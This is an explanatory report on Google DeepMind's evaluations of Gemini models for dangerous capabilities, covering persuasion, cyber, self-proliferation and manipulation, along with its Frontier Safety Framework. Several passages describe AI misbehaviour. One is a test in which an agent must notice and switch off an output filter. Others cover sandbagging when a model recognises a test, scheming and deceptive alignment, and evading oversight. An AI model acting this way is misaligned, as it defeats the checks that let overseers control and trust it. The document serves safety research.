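# Google DeepMind's research on evaluating frontier models for dangerous capabilities

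## Where the research began and the argument for it

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory and the maker of Gemini, a family of general-purpose models that hold conversations, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. Some of its researchers study whether such models could help cause a disaster, for example by giving an amateur useful help with a biological weapon or by breaking into a company's network. They use *dangerous capability evaluations*, which test whether a model is able to do something that could enable extreme harm, regardless of what it tends to do in practice. The researchers aim these tests at *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time.

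*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example of a dangerous-capability evaluation, "Make-me-say", a project that Mary Phuong led at Google DeepMind. In this game, a language model chats with a person who does not know they are playing and tries to get them to say a harmless word that the researchers picked in advance. Steering someone towards a hidden goal is a large part of manipulation, and researchers can count how often each model succeeds and compare the results.

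A high score in this game would not mean that the model manipulates its users. A different test, an *alignment evaluation*, measures whether a model is inclined to use its abilities for harm. A low score in the game is ambiguous, because the model may lack the skill or the researchers may have given it poor instructions. They therefore work on *elicitation*, the use of prompting, tools, extra computation or further training to bring out a model's best performance. Evaluations for weapons are further complicated because a determined person can already learn a good deal from a web search. Researchers call the extra ability that a model gives such a person *uplift*, and they group the weapons threats under the abbreviation CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

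The research began among people worried about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, define as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. In an August 2024 post, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, the laboratory's AGI Safety and Alignment team said that half of it worked on making models do what people intend, while the other half, Frontier Safety, developed and ran the dangerous capability evaluations. The team had between 30 and 50 people, depending on who was counted. Frontier Safety has since expanded beyond that team and now involves "a huge number of teams across Google", according to Shah and Farquhar (2026) in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*.

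### Before the tests had a name

In May 2022, Rohin Shah and Geoffrey Irving advertised for researchers and engineers to join two teams at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind). The Alignment Team studied how to prevent AI systems from knowingly acting against their designers' wishes. The Scalable Alignment Team aimed to make highly capable systems do what humans want, even when humans find it hard to know what that is.

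Three items in the advertisement resemble the later research on dangerous capabilities. The Scalable Alignment team planned to "red team" models, which means deliberately searching for failures that do not occur in normal use. Shah and Irving wrote that the rest of the plan would miss rare failures without this step. They also listed the team's past analyses of long-term alignment risks and of harms that language models already cause. The Alignment Team was trying to demonstrate inner alignment failures, in which a model learns to pursue a goal other than the one its designers intended.

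The 2022 advertisement did not mention dangerous capability evaluation, which has a different aim from red teaming. Red teamers look for malfunctions so that somebody can fix them. Capability evaluators measure what a model can do, which often involves no malfunction. A model that finds security holes in software on request, for example, is working as intended. The advertisement is best read as a precursor, written by people who already cared about catastrophic failures and were used to looking for problems.

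The term "capability evaluations" appears by March 2023 in an outline of the alignment team's strategy, shared by Victoria Krakovna and Shah. The outline gave the team's own views, without DeepMind's official endorsement. It listed these evaluations among the methods for detecting models with dangerous properties, named Phuong as the project's leader and said that other laboratories were taking part. Krakovna and Shah called the project one of the team's big bets. They were less confident than OpenAI that techniques for building aligned models would work by default, so they relied more on ways of noticing when a model had become dangerous. The idea was also being discussed outside DeepMind. In February 2023 Steven Adler, Anne le Roux and Jade Leung, who was then at OpenAI, had organised a one-day workshop on the subject, and Shevlane and colleagues thank its participants in their paper of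 May 2023. The team later credited that paper with the basic principles in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*.

### The case for looking

Ten of that paper's 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind. The others included two people from OpenAI, one from Anthropic, one from the Alignment Research Center (a non-profit that had tested GPT-4 before its release), and researchers from policy institutes and from universities in Britain and Canada. Employees of competing companies had agreed in writing on what to look for, which helps in creating a common standard. Their agreement does not make the standard correct, and some of the people setting it worked for companies that would have to meet it.

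The researchers argue that a company could produce a model skilled at deception or weapons design without intending to. General-purpose models acquire their capabilities in training, which developers steer imperfectly, often failing to foresee the results. A person might then misuse those skills, or the model might use them harmfully without being asked, through a failure of alignment. Both dangers are greatest at the frontier, where models can do more and researchers understand them less. The researchers also note that large-scale harm is hard to cause and that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail at it, so a gain in capability could matter a great deal.

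"Model evaluation for extreme risks" defines extreme harm as harm that is very large even relative to how widely a model is used. One criterion is the scale of impact, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage. The other is disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states, the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments, or "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse". The second criterion is much looser than the first, and reasonable people could disagree for years about whether public discourse had eroded significantly and whether a model was to blame.

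To show that the worry is common, the authors cite a 2022 survey of language processing specialists by Michael and colleagues, in which 36% of respondents found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey shows that concern was widespread in the field, but it is weak evidence of how likely such a catastrophe is.

The argument doesn't cover two kinds of harm. One comes from models that do an important job badly, which ordinary accuracy tests can catch. The other is structural harm, which depends especially on how AI interacts with wider social, political and economic forces. Testing a model by itself reveals less about this second kind.

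### Why ability and inclination need separate tests

Shevlane and colleagues would treat a model that can design a pathogen as highly dangerous, even if it always behaves well when its makers watch it, because a thief or a clever user may get round that good behaviour. Their rule of thumb is to ask whether a model's capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if somebody misused it or its alignment failed. If so, the developer needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance from alignment evaluations before releasing it.

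The two tests also call for different amounts of proof. One clear success shows that a model can do something, but showing that it will not misbehave takes evidence from a great range of situations, including ones in which misbehaviour would benefit the model. The authors give the example of a model that says it does not object to being shut down. Researchers can infer little from that answer about what the model would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown. The authors expected comprehensive alignment evaluations to be the hardest part of the project.

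Three years later that still looked right. Farquhar, who helped write the 2023 paper, and Shah say that an alignment evaluation project is usually "either important or tractable, but not both". Their team has built honeypots, which are realistic situations drawn from actual deployment that give a model an opportunity to commit sabotage. They guess that these would miss a very competent schemer but might catch an early, clumsier one. They also found that Gemini may behave worse when it recognises a test, because it took the exercise for a measure of strategic ability. The two kinds of evaluation can therefore be hard to separate in practice, since a test meant to measure a model's inclinations may measure its capabilities instead.

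For capabilities, Shevlane and colleagues drew up a list of nine, which they call non-exhaustive.

| Capability | What a model that has it could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit flaws in software or hardware, and evade detection once inside a network |
| Deception | Tell believable lies, remember what to withhold, pass for a human |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shift people's beliefs, or talk them into acts they would otherwise refuse |
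| Political strategy | Plan how an actor could gain influence among many rivals |
| Weapons acquisition | Get access to existing weapons, or help to build new ones, including biological ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many dependent steps and adapt them when something goes wrong |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, or make existing ones better at dangerous tasks |
| Situational awareness | Tell whether it is in training, under test or in real use |
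| Self-proliferation | Break out of its local environment, earn money, rent computers and run other AI systems |

Most of the nine capabilities are useful for attacking or influencing people. Situational awareness is included because a misaligned model that knows when it is being tested can adjust its behavior. The authors expect the worst cases to combine several of the nine, some of which may come from a user, hired workers or other AI systems. A model that fails each test individually could therefore still provide a capability that someone needs to carry out a harmful plan.

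The paper argues by reasoning alone and reports no experiment of its own. Reasoning is enough to support the central point, that capability needs its own test because a well-behaved model can still be dangerous in the wrong hands. It cannot establish whether any model of 2023 had one of the nine abilities, or whether success at "Make-me-say" predicts manipulation outside the game. It also leaves open how much ability is "sufficient" for extreme harm, and the rule of thumb depends on that threshold. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues began to supply measurements by testing Gemini, and Google DeepMind first published thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for detecting and managing severe risks.

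### What the results are for

Much of the paper is about the decisions that test results should inform, since a test that changes nothing is of little use. The first comes before training is complete. Developers should test smaller or earlier models, try to forecast what the next one will be able to do, and repeat the tests at intervals while it trains. If a result is bad enough, they should delay or pause the run. They can then investigate the cause, change the data or the methods, or train a weaker model instead. In a footnote, the authors advise against making customers or investors hard promises about a release date, because these would make it expensive to act on a worrying result.

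The next stage is deployment, where results should inform whether to release a model and under what restrictions. The authors want exposure to grow gradually as evidence of safety builds up, and testing to continue after release, because users discover new applications and developers add new tools. They would extend this to use inside the company, since a coding assistant that only employees can reach could still insert subtle vulnerabilities into the company's code.

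On transparency, they recommend telling other developers or regulators about alarming results, sharing risk assessments before release, publishing findings for other scientists and giving policymakers demonstrations. They say security has to guard against insiders, outside attackers and the model itself. Their suggestions include isolating a risky model from other systems and requiring two people to authorise any change to the infrastructure that runs it.

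The paper argues that there is no substitute for testing by the developer's own staff, who know the model and have the deepest access to it, but that outside researchers and independent auditors should test it too. It also suggests an internal evaluation group that is independent of the teams building the models and reports directly to the organisation's leaders.

Recent events at Google make that suggestion more relevant. In August 2026 the company was preparing to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team assesses risks from Gemini, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, as Darth Sahara reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026). The move would take these assessors further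 from the people who build the models but closer to the company's lobbying, and evaluators need independence from both. DIGITIMES describes concern inside Google that the team could lose independence and become less able to spot risks in new models.

### Limits and hazards the authors admit

Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge that testing will miss some dangers. Some harm depends on the world outside the model. A system that is harmless today might become dangerous when it can use tools that nobody has released yet, or society might prove more fragile than expected. Nobody can write a test for a threat that no one has thought of. Forecasts from small models fail when an ability appears only at larger scale. In 2023 there were also few outside auditors to check a developer's work.

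Hidden ability is a more awkward problem because it undermines tests that researchers did think to run. OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could improve its performance significantly. An evaluator who tested the model at its launch would have underestimated it because nobody yet knew the technique. A model aware of its situation might also behave well on purpose while under test. The last limit on the list is that people may trust a passed test too much and release a risky model. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), the laboratory's public summary of the paper, repeats the warning that evaluation is "not a panacea".

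Testing can also do harm. Datasets and elicitation methods built to reveal a dangerous skill could help someone else produce it. Tests can affect real people, too. When the Alignment Research Center evaluated GPT-4, it used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. Developers might also train models to pass the tests, by accident or on purpose, and the paper compares doing so on purpose to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions. It suggests keeping some tests private. That helps with cheating, but if companies discard every model that fails, they may still come to favour, over the years, training methods that produce models good at looking safe.

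Publishing evaluation results could also undermine safety, even though openness is one of the four things that evaluation is meant to make possible. A strong score on a dangerous task usually means a strong model, so a competitor who sees the score may learn that it has fallen behind and cut corners on safety to catch up. Google itself is under competitive pressure. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports delays, departures and a demand for quick results under Koray Kavukcuoglu, as Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman. Shevlane and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers tell each other only when a model crosses a high capability threshold, hold back the details until release, and rely more on sharing alignment results. Their proposal would therefore depend more on alignment evaluations, the kind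 they expected to be hardest to build.

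## Tests run on Gemini models

In January 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues ran Google DeepMind's first broad programme of dangerous capability evaluations on the Gemini 1.0 models, which Google had released a month earlier. Their paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), covers persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and self-reasoning (a model's ability to work out facts about its own situation and act on them). They found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs.

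The researchers tested Gemini Pro and the larger Gemini Ultra. In the persuasion studies, the models chatted with people. For tasks on a computer, the researchers ran each model as an *agent*, using software called scaffolding that repeatedly prompts the model, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. The agents could type commands into a Bash shell, a text window for controlling a computer, and use a browser that presents web pages as text.

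### The four areas

In her July talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong (2024) divided persuasion into four skills, and the team had a task for each. In "Charm Offensive" the model tries to make a good impression on a person, who then rates it. In "Hidden Agenda" it tries to get the person to do something without revealing that aim. In "Web of Lies" it argues for an answer, sometimes a wrong one, to a factual question. In "Money Talks" it openly tries to convince the person to give money to charity.

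*Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on a family of smaller open models, includes scores for several models from samples of 100 participants. On the three Hidden Agenda requests, which test covert persuasion, Gemini 1.0 Pro persuaded 43%, 4% and 4% of people, while the larger Ultra persuaded 18%, 18% and 14%. In Web of Lies, both models moved people's beliefs much more when they argued for the correct answer than for the wrong one. The average shifts were 22% and 9% for Pro, and 21% and 1% for Ultra, whose 1% is too small to distinguish from no effect.

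The cybersecurity tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text. Phuong's team used three sets that varied in realism and difficulty. Ultra could solve various entry-level challenges, according to *Gemini* (2023), the company's technical report on the models, but every model struggled when a challenge required longer exploration and planning. The researchers also asked the models to spot vulnerabilities in source code and to recognise software updates that fix security flaws, and accuracy on both tasks was notably low.

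In the self-proliferation tests, the agents attempted tasks that a system would have to do to support or improve itself, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, building a product people would pay for, or reproducing a research paper from scratch. They did not come close to succeeding on most of these tasks.

The self-reasoning tasks look ordinary but require the agent to notice something about its own set-up. In one, the agent has to write an angry email containing a swear word, but a filter blocks swear words in its output. It can finish only if it realises the filter exists and turns it off. Without hints, the models were generally unable to notice opportunities like this.

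Google tested the models' knowledge of weapons separately. Experts graded answers to 50 adversarial questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the company asked Ultra more than 360 closed-ended questions about chemical hazards. Google concluded that the models were unlikely to give out information that would lead to catastrophic harm.

The phrase "early warning signs" fits these results fairly well. Both models could do a little of what the tests required, and somewhat more in persuasion. But Phuong said in her talk that the tests were "definitely not at the threshold" at which drastic action would be justified, so passing all of them would not show that a model was dangerous. Easy tests are still useful because a model that cannot solve a beginner's puzzle is unlikely to break into a well-defended network, provided that the testers have drawn out its full abilities.

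### Partial credit for a failed task

If an agent fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate could be 5% or one in a billion. Evaluators want to know which, because if a model succeeds occasionally, its successor may succeed most of the time.

Phuong and colleagues therefore split a task into milestones. Setting up a Bitcoin wallet, for example, means downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address. The agent attempts each milestone from a prepared state in which the earlier ones are already complete. If *p*₁ is its chance of passing the first milestone, *p*₂ its chance of passing the second once the first is done, and so on, then its chance of completing the whole task is

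*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

The task "Implement paper", which asks a model to reproduce a research paper, has four milestones. The team gave Pro and Ultra ten runs each at every milestone, and both models failed all forty. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a statistical paper that reanalyses this record, explains how the team estimated the chance of success from these failures. The team first treated every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After ten failures, the average estimate for a single milestone is then 1 in 12, and multiplying four of these gives about 1 in 20,700 for the whole task. The team reported a more cautious figure, a ceiling of less than 1 in 2,700, which the true chance should fall below with 97.5% probability. The same calculation applied to ten failed runs of the undivided task would give a ceiling of about 28%.

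Much of that improvement depends on assuming that the agent must pass all four milestones in order. The ceiling also applies to one complete attempt, whereas a real agent could keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* calculates how many attempts at individual steps an agent could make with the forty failures still supporting, at 97.5% confidence, an overall risk of success under 1%. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress, as people working on a computer usually do.

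When an agent cannot pass a milestone, the researchers measure how much help it would need. The agent proposes several next actions, and the researchers rank them by how likely the model was to produce them. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that would make progress. If that is number *i* on the list, the help counts as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Choosing the first proposal counts as 1 bit, and choosing the third counts as about 3.6. If an agent stuck on "Implement paper" needed just those two choices to pass, it would have received about 4.6 bits of help, which the method converts into a 1 in 24 chance of passing alone. As a last resort, the researchers write a solution themselves and measure how likely the model was to produce it.

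Phuong hoped to plot the bits over time and predict when a model would need none. A model that needs 5 bits looks closer to success than one that needs 50, even though both score zero on the task.

The idea is good, but its estimates are too low. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on ten tasks that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 could sometimes solve, running each whole task 100 times to find the true success rate. The milestone estimates were accurate for nine of the ten tasks when a run counted as a success only if it passed every milestone in order. When any correct final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the estimate's margin of error on seven of the ten, because agents found routes that the test's designers had not planned for.

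The expert method did worse, underestimating the agent's success rate on every task. It counts 1 bit even when the agent's first choice is perfect, so each easy step halves the estimate. In one of the ten tasks, the agent only had to submit a number, double it, submit the result and so on. It succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert method's estimate was about 0.4%, which is about what eight flawless steps would produce. An estimate that is too low makes a model look safer than it is, so a bound such as 1 in 2,700 should carry little weight in a safety decision unless there is only one way to do the task.

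### Forecasts and later results

In late 2023 the team also asked eight superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, when frontier models would reach certain dangerous levels of capability. For some levels they answered 2025 or 2027, which Phuong called quite short timelines. Her own data also suggested rapid progress. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed 1.0 Ultra by only two or three months, yet it scored about 20% higher on most of the tests and about 10% higher on some persuasion measures.

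Later results partly support the forecasts. Success on self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models. The institute also found that models went from apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2023 to, by 2025, tasks that normally need ten years of experience. These tests differ from the ones Phuong's team used, so the results don't show whether any one forecast was right. The institute also cautions that self-replication skills have improved only in controlled, simplified environments. Still, the 2024 scores did not mean that there was plenty of time in cybersecurity.

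### Cyberattacks stage by stage

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) started from real attacks rather than capture-the-flag challenges, whose scores give defenders little idea of what to protect. They argue that the main danger is that AI could reduce the time and rare expertise that advanced attacks have long required.

Google DeepMind analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and identified seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and the use of previously unknown flaws. The team then divided attacks into stages, from scouting the target to stealing the data, and used incident records and interviews with experts to find the stages that required the most resources from attackers. It chose 50 challenges to test the skills needed at those stages. The challenges came from the private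 collection of the company Pattern Labs, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

Google DeepMind tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges. The model had 30 turns per challenge, with one command per turn, and solved 11 of them.

| Difficulty | What a challenge required | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Following basic instructions | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | Using common flaws in a new setting | 4 of 8 |
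| Medium | Combining several steps or flaws | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | Several insights and difficult programming, a challenge even for experienced practitioners | 1 of 12 |

The results by skill were less expected. The model passed 40% of the tests of operational security, which includes avoiding detection, and 30% of those involving malware development. It passed 11% of the tests of information gathering and only 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities, the skill most cyber evaluations concentrate on. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that evasion may depend less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. They concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities, and that AI at the time mainly made attacks faster and larger.

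The framework is more useful than this first set of results. It is meant to measure how much AI reduces the resources a task requires, for example by comparing how long the task takes with and without AI, but Gemini's scores are success rates, and the savings are inferred from them. With 50 challenges spread over several skills, a few lucky solutions could also change the ranking. Gemini 2.0 Flash is now several generations old, so its score is best used as a baseline.

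### Manipulation

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a *Critical Capability Level* (CCL) for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). A CCL is a capability level at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes measures against it. The new CCL concerns models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour, and Google DeepMind (2026) calls it exploratory.

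*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The studies were much larger than the 2024 persuasion tests and covered public policy, personal finance and health. The paper treats manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

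Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy or which of two invented food supplements they preferred. A third of the participants then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The rest had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which argued for one side. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics with half of these people. With the other half, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive or invent facts. All participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment. The researchers explained afterwards that the petitions and products were fictitious.

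Gemini was most effective in finance, where both versions beat the cards at changing beliefs and getting people to commit money. In public policy, both versions beat the cards at changing beliefs and winning petition signatures. In health, the model told to manipulate changed more people's minds than the cards did, but the model without that instruction was worse than the cards at strengthening views people already held, and neither version had a significant effect on what people did. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on 22 of 24 comparisons, so results from one country don't reliably predict results in another.

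The researchers also counted manipulative tactics in the policy conversations and found them in 30.3% of responses when the model was instructed to use them and 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two versions usually had similar effects on participants. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, and maligning outsiders with more. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when a conversation was already going badly.

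These results are good evidence that a conversation with Gemini can change people's minds, but weaker evidence that manipulation is the reason. Unlike a card, the model can answer questions, and Akbulut and colleagues accept that talking with it may have helped people engage with the details of an investment. If a model told not to deceive does about as well as one told to manipulate, most of the effect may come from the conversation itself. The experiments also stop well short of severe harm, which would be unethical to cause, so relating a few dollars of a participant's bonus to a campaign against millions of people still requires judgment.

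### What a failed test can mean

When Gemini 2.0 Flash solved one of the hard challenges, it showed that it could do so with the tools it had and no defender trying to stop it. Failures are harder to interpret than successes, because a model can fail a test for reasons other than lack of ability.

A model may fail a test because it had poor instructions or tools. Phuong reported that her team raised scores by about another 30% within a few weeks of elicitation. Many of Flash's failures in the cyber tests were simple typing errors, such as invented options for a command, and better software around the model might well have prevented some of them. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recommended that testers do some basic elicitation, look at the remaining failures and separate those that a little more work would probably fix. Google DeepMind has mainly responded by giving models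 better scaffolding and more attempts. When it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on machine learning research problems, it allowed the equivalent of 32 hours on each problem, divided into 16 runs of two hours or 43 runs of 45 minutes, and used the best result on most problems (*Gemini 2.5*, 2025).

A test may also be a poor measure of the danger it is meant to represent. For example, on the same research problems, where a weak example solution scores 0 and an expert's scores 1, Gemini's best runs scored between 0.5 and 1.25, beating the expert on two problems. That did not reach the company's *alert threshold*, a score set below a CCL to warn that the CCL may be near. Google DeepMind had put the threshold above human performance because the problems are short and self-contained, which makes them especially easy for AI compared with the rest of a researcher's job. This reasoning is sensible, but it makes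 the result depend on someone's judgment of how much easier the test is than the job. The company also pays outside groups to design their own tests, which may catch blind spots that its staff share.

The last possibility is that the model recognises the test and does badly on purpose. In 2025 Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and found it moderate at stealth and poor at situational awareness, which made deliberate failure by that model less likely. Each new model needs the same check, because better reasoning should make tests easier to recognise. Shah and Farquhar found that Gemini sometimes mistakes an exercise for a measure of strategic ability, which suggests that later models do notice when they are being tested. That mistake does no harm in a capability test, since a model that thinks its ability is being graded has a reason to try, but a model that recognised the test and saw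 an advantage in a low score would be a problem.

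## How test results decide a release

Google's Frontier Safety Framework connects test results to decisions about releasing a model. The company first issued it in May 2024 and has revised it three times, most recently as version 3.1 in April 2026. Experts first work out how a model could help cause a disaster, and at the end of the process a group inside the company decides whether to accept the risk.

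### From threat to decision

The experts' initial work is called *threat modelling*. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each CCL at the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. For cyberattacks, Google studied at least ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). One or two specialists estimated what each stage of an attack had cost, and Google estimated how much of that stage AI could foreseeably automate.

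*Early warning evaluations* then measure how close a model is to a CCL. Google tries to give the model the tools and extra computation that people with access to it are likely to add. These tests are the core of a "critical capability assessment", which Google normally conducts before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company. An updated version needs another assessment only if it is materially more capable and the improvement could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk.

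When a model crosses the alert threshold for a CCL, experts judge how close the model is to the CCL, and Google draws up a response plan. Most plans involve mitigations, but an alert doesn't automatically lead to them. Google may instead move the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable. This can be reasonable, since a test may turn out to be easier than its designers thought.

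Security mitigations protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards. Deployment mitigations include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and closing abusive accounts. Google tests these measures and estimates the risk that remains. If the model has reached a CCL, the company must also prepare a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. An internal governance body then decides. For Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released in August 2025, that body was Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025).

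Version 3.1 has five CCLs and two *Tracked Capability Levels* (TCLs), which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. A model that reaches a TCL needs an assessment of the remaining risk but not a safety case.

| Threshold | What a model at this level does | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift TCL | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | None specified |
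| CBRN uplift CCL | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift CCL | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation CCL (exploratory) | Changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness TCL | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | None specified |
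| Research acceleration CCL | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| Research automation CCL | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND. Google added Level 2+, which has extra protection against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers.

The framework sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk, and Google says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". For example, no single test can show whether a model has reached the cyber CCL, because the model must provide "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Suppose that writing malicious software makes up 40% of the cost of an attack, and that a model can do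 this part almost for free. A good test of the model's programming can support the estimate that the attack becomes about 40% cheaper. But the added harm also depends on how many more people would attempt the attack at the lower price and how well defenders would respond. Evidence on those points has to come from past attacks, expert estimates and records of how people misuse models after release.

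Google has more direct evidence for the research thresholds because it can check whether its own AI research has sped up. It argues that other groups are unlikely to put much more effort into using its models for AI research than Google does. This assumption is reasonable for AI research but would be a poor one for weapons, where Google cannot observe the people it is worried about.

### What each version changed

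Google introduced its *Frontier Safety Framework* with version 1.0 in May 2024. Version 2.0, in February 2025, dealt mainly with misuse but included an exploratory section on *deceptive alignment*, in which a model secretly works against the people overseeing it. Version 3.0, in September 2025, added harmful manipulation and, as Google DeepMind put it, "sharpened" the CCL definitions to pick out the most critical threats. It had separate sets of CCLs for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. Version 3.1 introduced the TCLs, combined machine learning research and misalignment into one area, and raised the recommended security for the misuse CCLs to level 2+.

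The merger made the rules on misalignment stricter in some ways and looser in others. Version 3.0 had a CCL called "Instrumental Reasoning Level 1", defined in almost the same words as the new TCL for stealth and situational awareness. Google had tested models against the old CCL but set no explicit rules for accepting the risk. The TCL has such rules, including periodic risk assessments that cover dangerous uses inside the company. But a model that reaches the TCL no longer counts as having reached a CCL, so Google does not have to write a safety case. Google also dropped a higher level for models that could undermine human control even while people monitored their outputs and written reasoning.

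### Other companies' models and trusted testers

When Google judges the remaining risk of misuse, it may consider other public models. If another company's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. It can also accept weaker security for a model's weights if similar models are protected at the same level.

The reasoning is sound for a single release, because a criminal who can get the same help elsewhere gains little from Gemini. But if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest, and the total risk could grow even though each company considered its own contribution small. The provision also means that test scores alone do not settle whether Google may release a model. The same model could be unacceptable in March and acceptable in June because a competitor had released a comparable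 one in between.

Assessment normally comes before release, but a footnote lets Google skip the critical capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers. The governance body must first find that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a TCL or CCL, and for a CCL this requires a safety case. In effect, Google assumes the model has dangerous capabilities and relies on controlling who can use it. This is a sensible way to let outsiders try a model early if the group is small and Google knows who is in it. It becomes harder to justify as the group grows, and the framework sets no maximum size.

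### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, before publishing its safety report (Fortune, 2025). Under version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company assessed the model for risks from CBRN threats, cyberattacks, machine learning research and deceptive alignment. The model was the first to reach the alert threshold for cyber capabilities. Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard cyber challenges, compared with one for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google concluded that 2.5 Pro had not reached the critical capability level (CCL) for cyber, but it added mitigations and began testing more often.

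Deep Think, released that August, is a version of Gemini 2.5 that follows several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google ran the full set of evaluations because the model seemed exceptionally capable compared with 2.5 Pro. It solved 4 of the 12 hard cyber challenges, which was no great advance. Its CBRN results were more worrying. Deep Think often gave more detailed answers than earlier models, and experts considered some of these answers potentially actionable. It also provided uplift at some stages of some routes to harm. Google found that the model had reached the CBRN alert threshold, but said that further study was needed to decide whether it had reached the CCL.

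Google released the model before finishing that study. It added measures to block dangerous answers, monitored use for serious abuse, restricted or closed abusive accounts, and had testers try to defeat these protections. An internal safety case supported the decision to release. Google did not publish details of the threats it had considered, to avoid helping attackers. This made it hard for outsiders to judge whether the protections matched those threats.

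By November, Google had concluded that Deep Think had not reached the CCL. The company had acted as though the danger might be real before it settled the question. That was cautious, though delaying the release until the study was finished would have been more cautious.

### Gemini 3 Pro

In November 2025, Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro under version 3.0 and found that it had reached none of the CCLs. The table compares its results with those of Deep Think.

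| Area | Deep Think, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Uplift at some stages; alert threshold reached, CCL undecided | Mostly saved time; below the alert threshold |
| Cyber | 4 of 12 hard challenges; alert threshold reached, CCL not reached | 11 of 12 hard challenges, 0 of 13 full attacks; alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
| Harmful manipulation | Not yet part of the framework | More effective than printed arguments, no significant gain over 2.5 Pro; below the alert threshold |
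| Machine learning research | Average score of 0.96, where 1 matches an expert's solution; CCL not reached | Better than 2.5 models, especially on two tasks; well below the alert threshold |
| Situational awareness and stealth | 3 of 11 and 1 of 4 challenges; CCL not reached | 3 of 11 and 1 of 4 challenges; CCL not reached |

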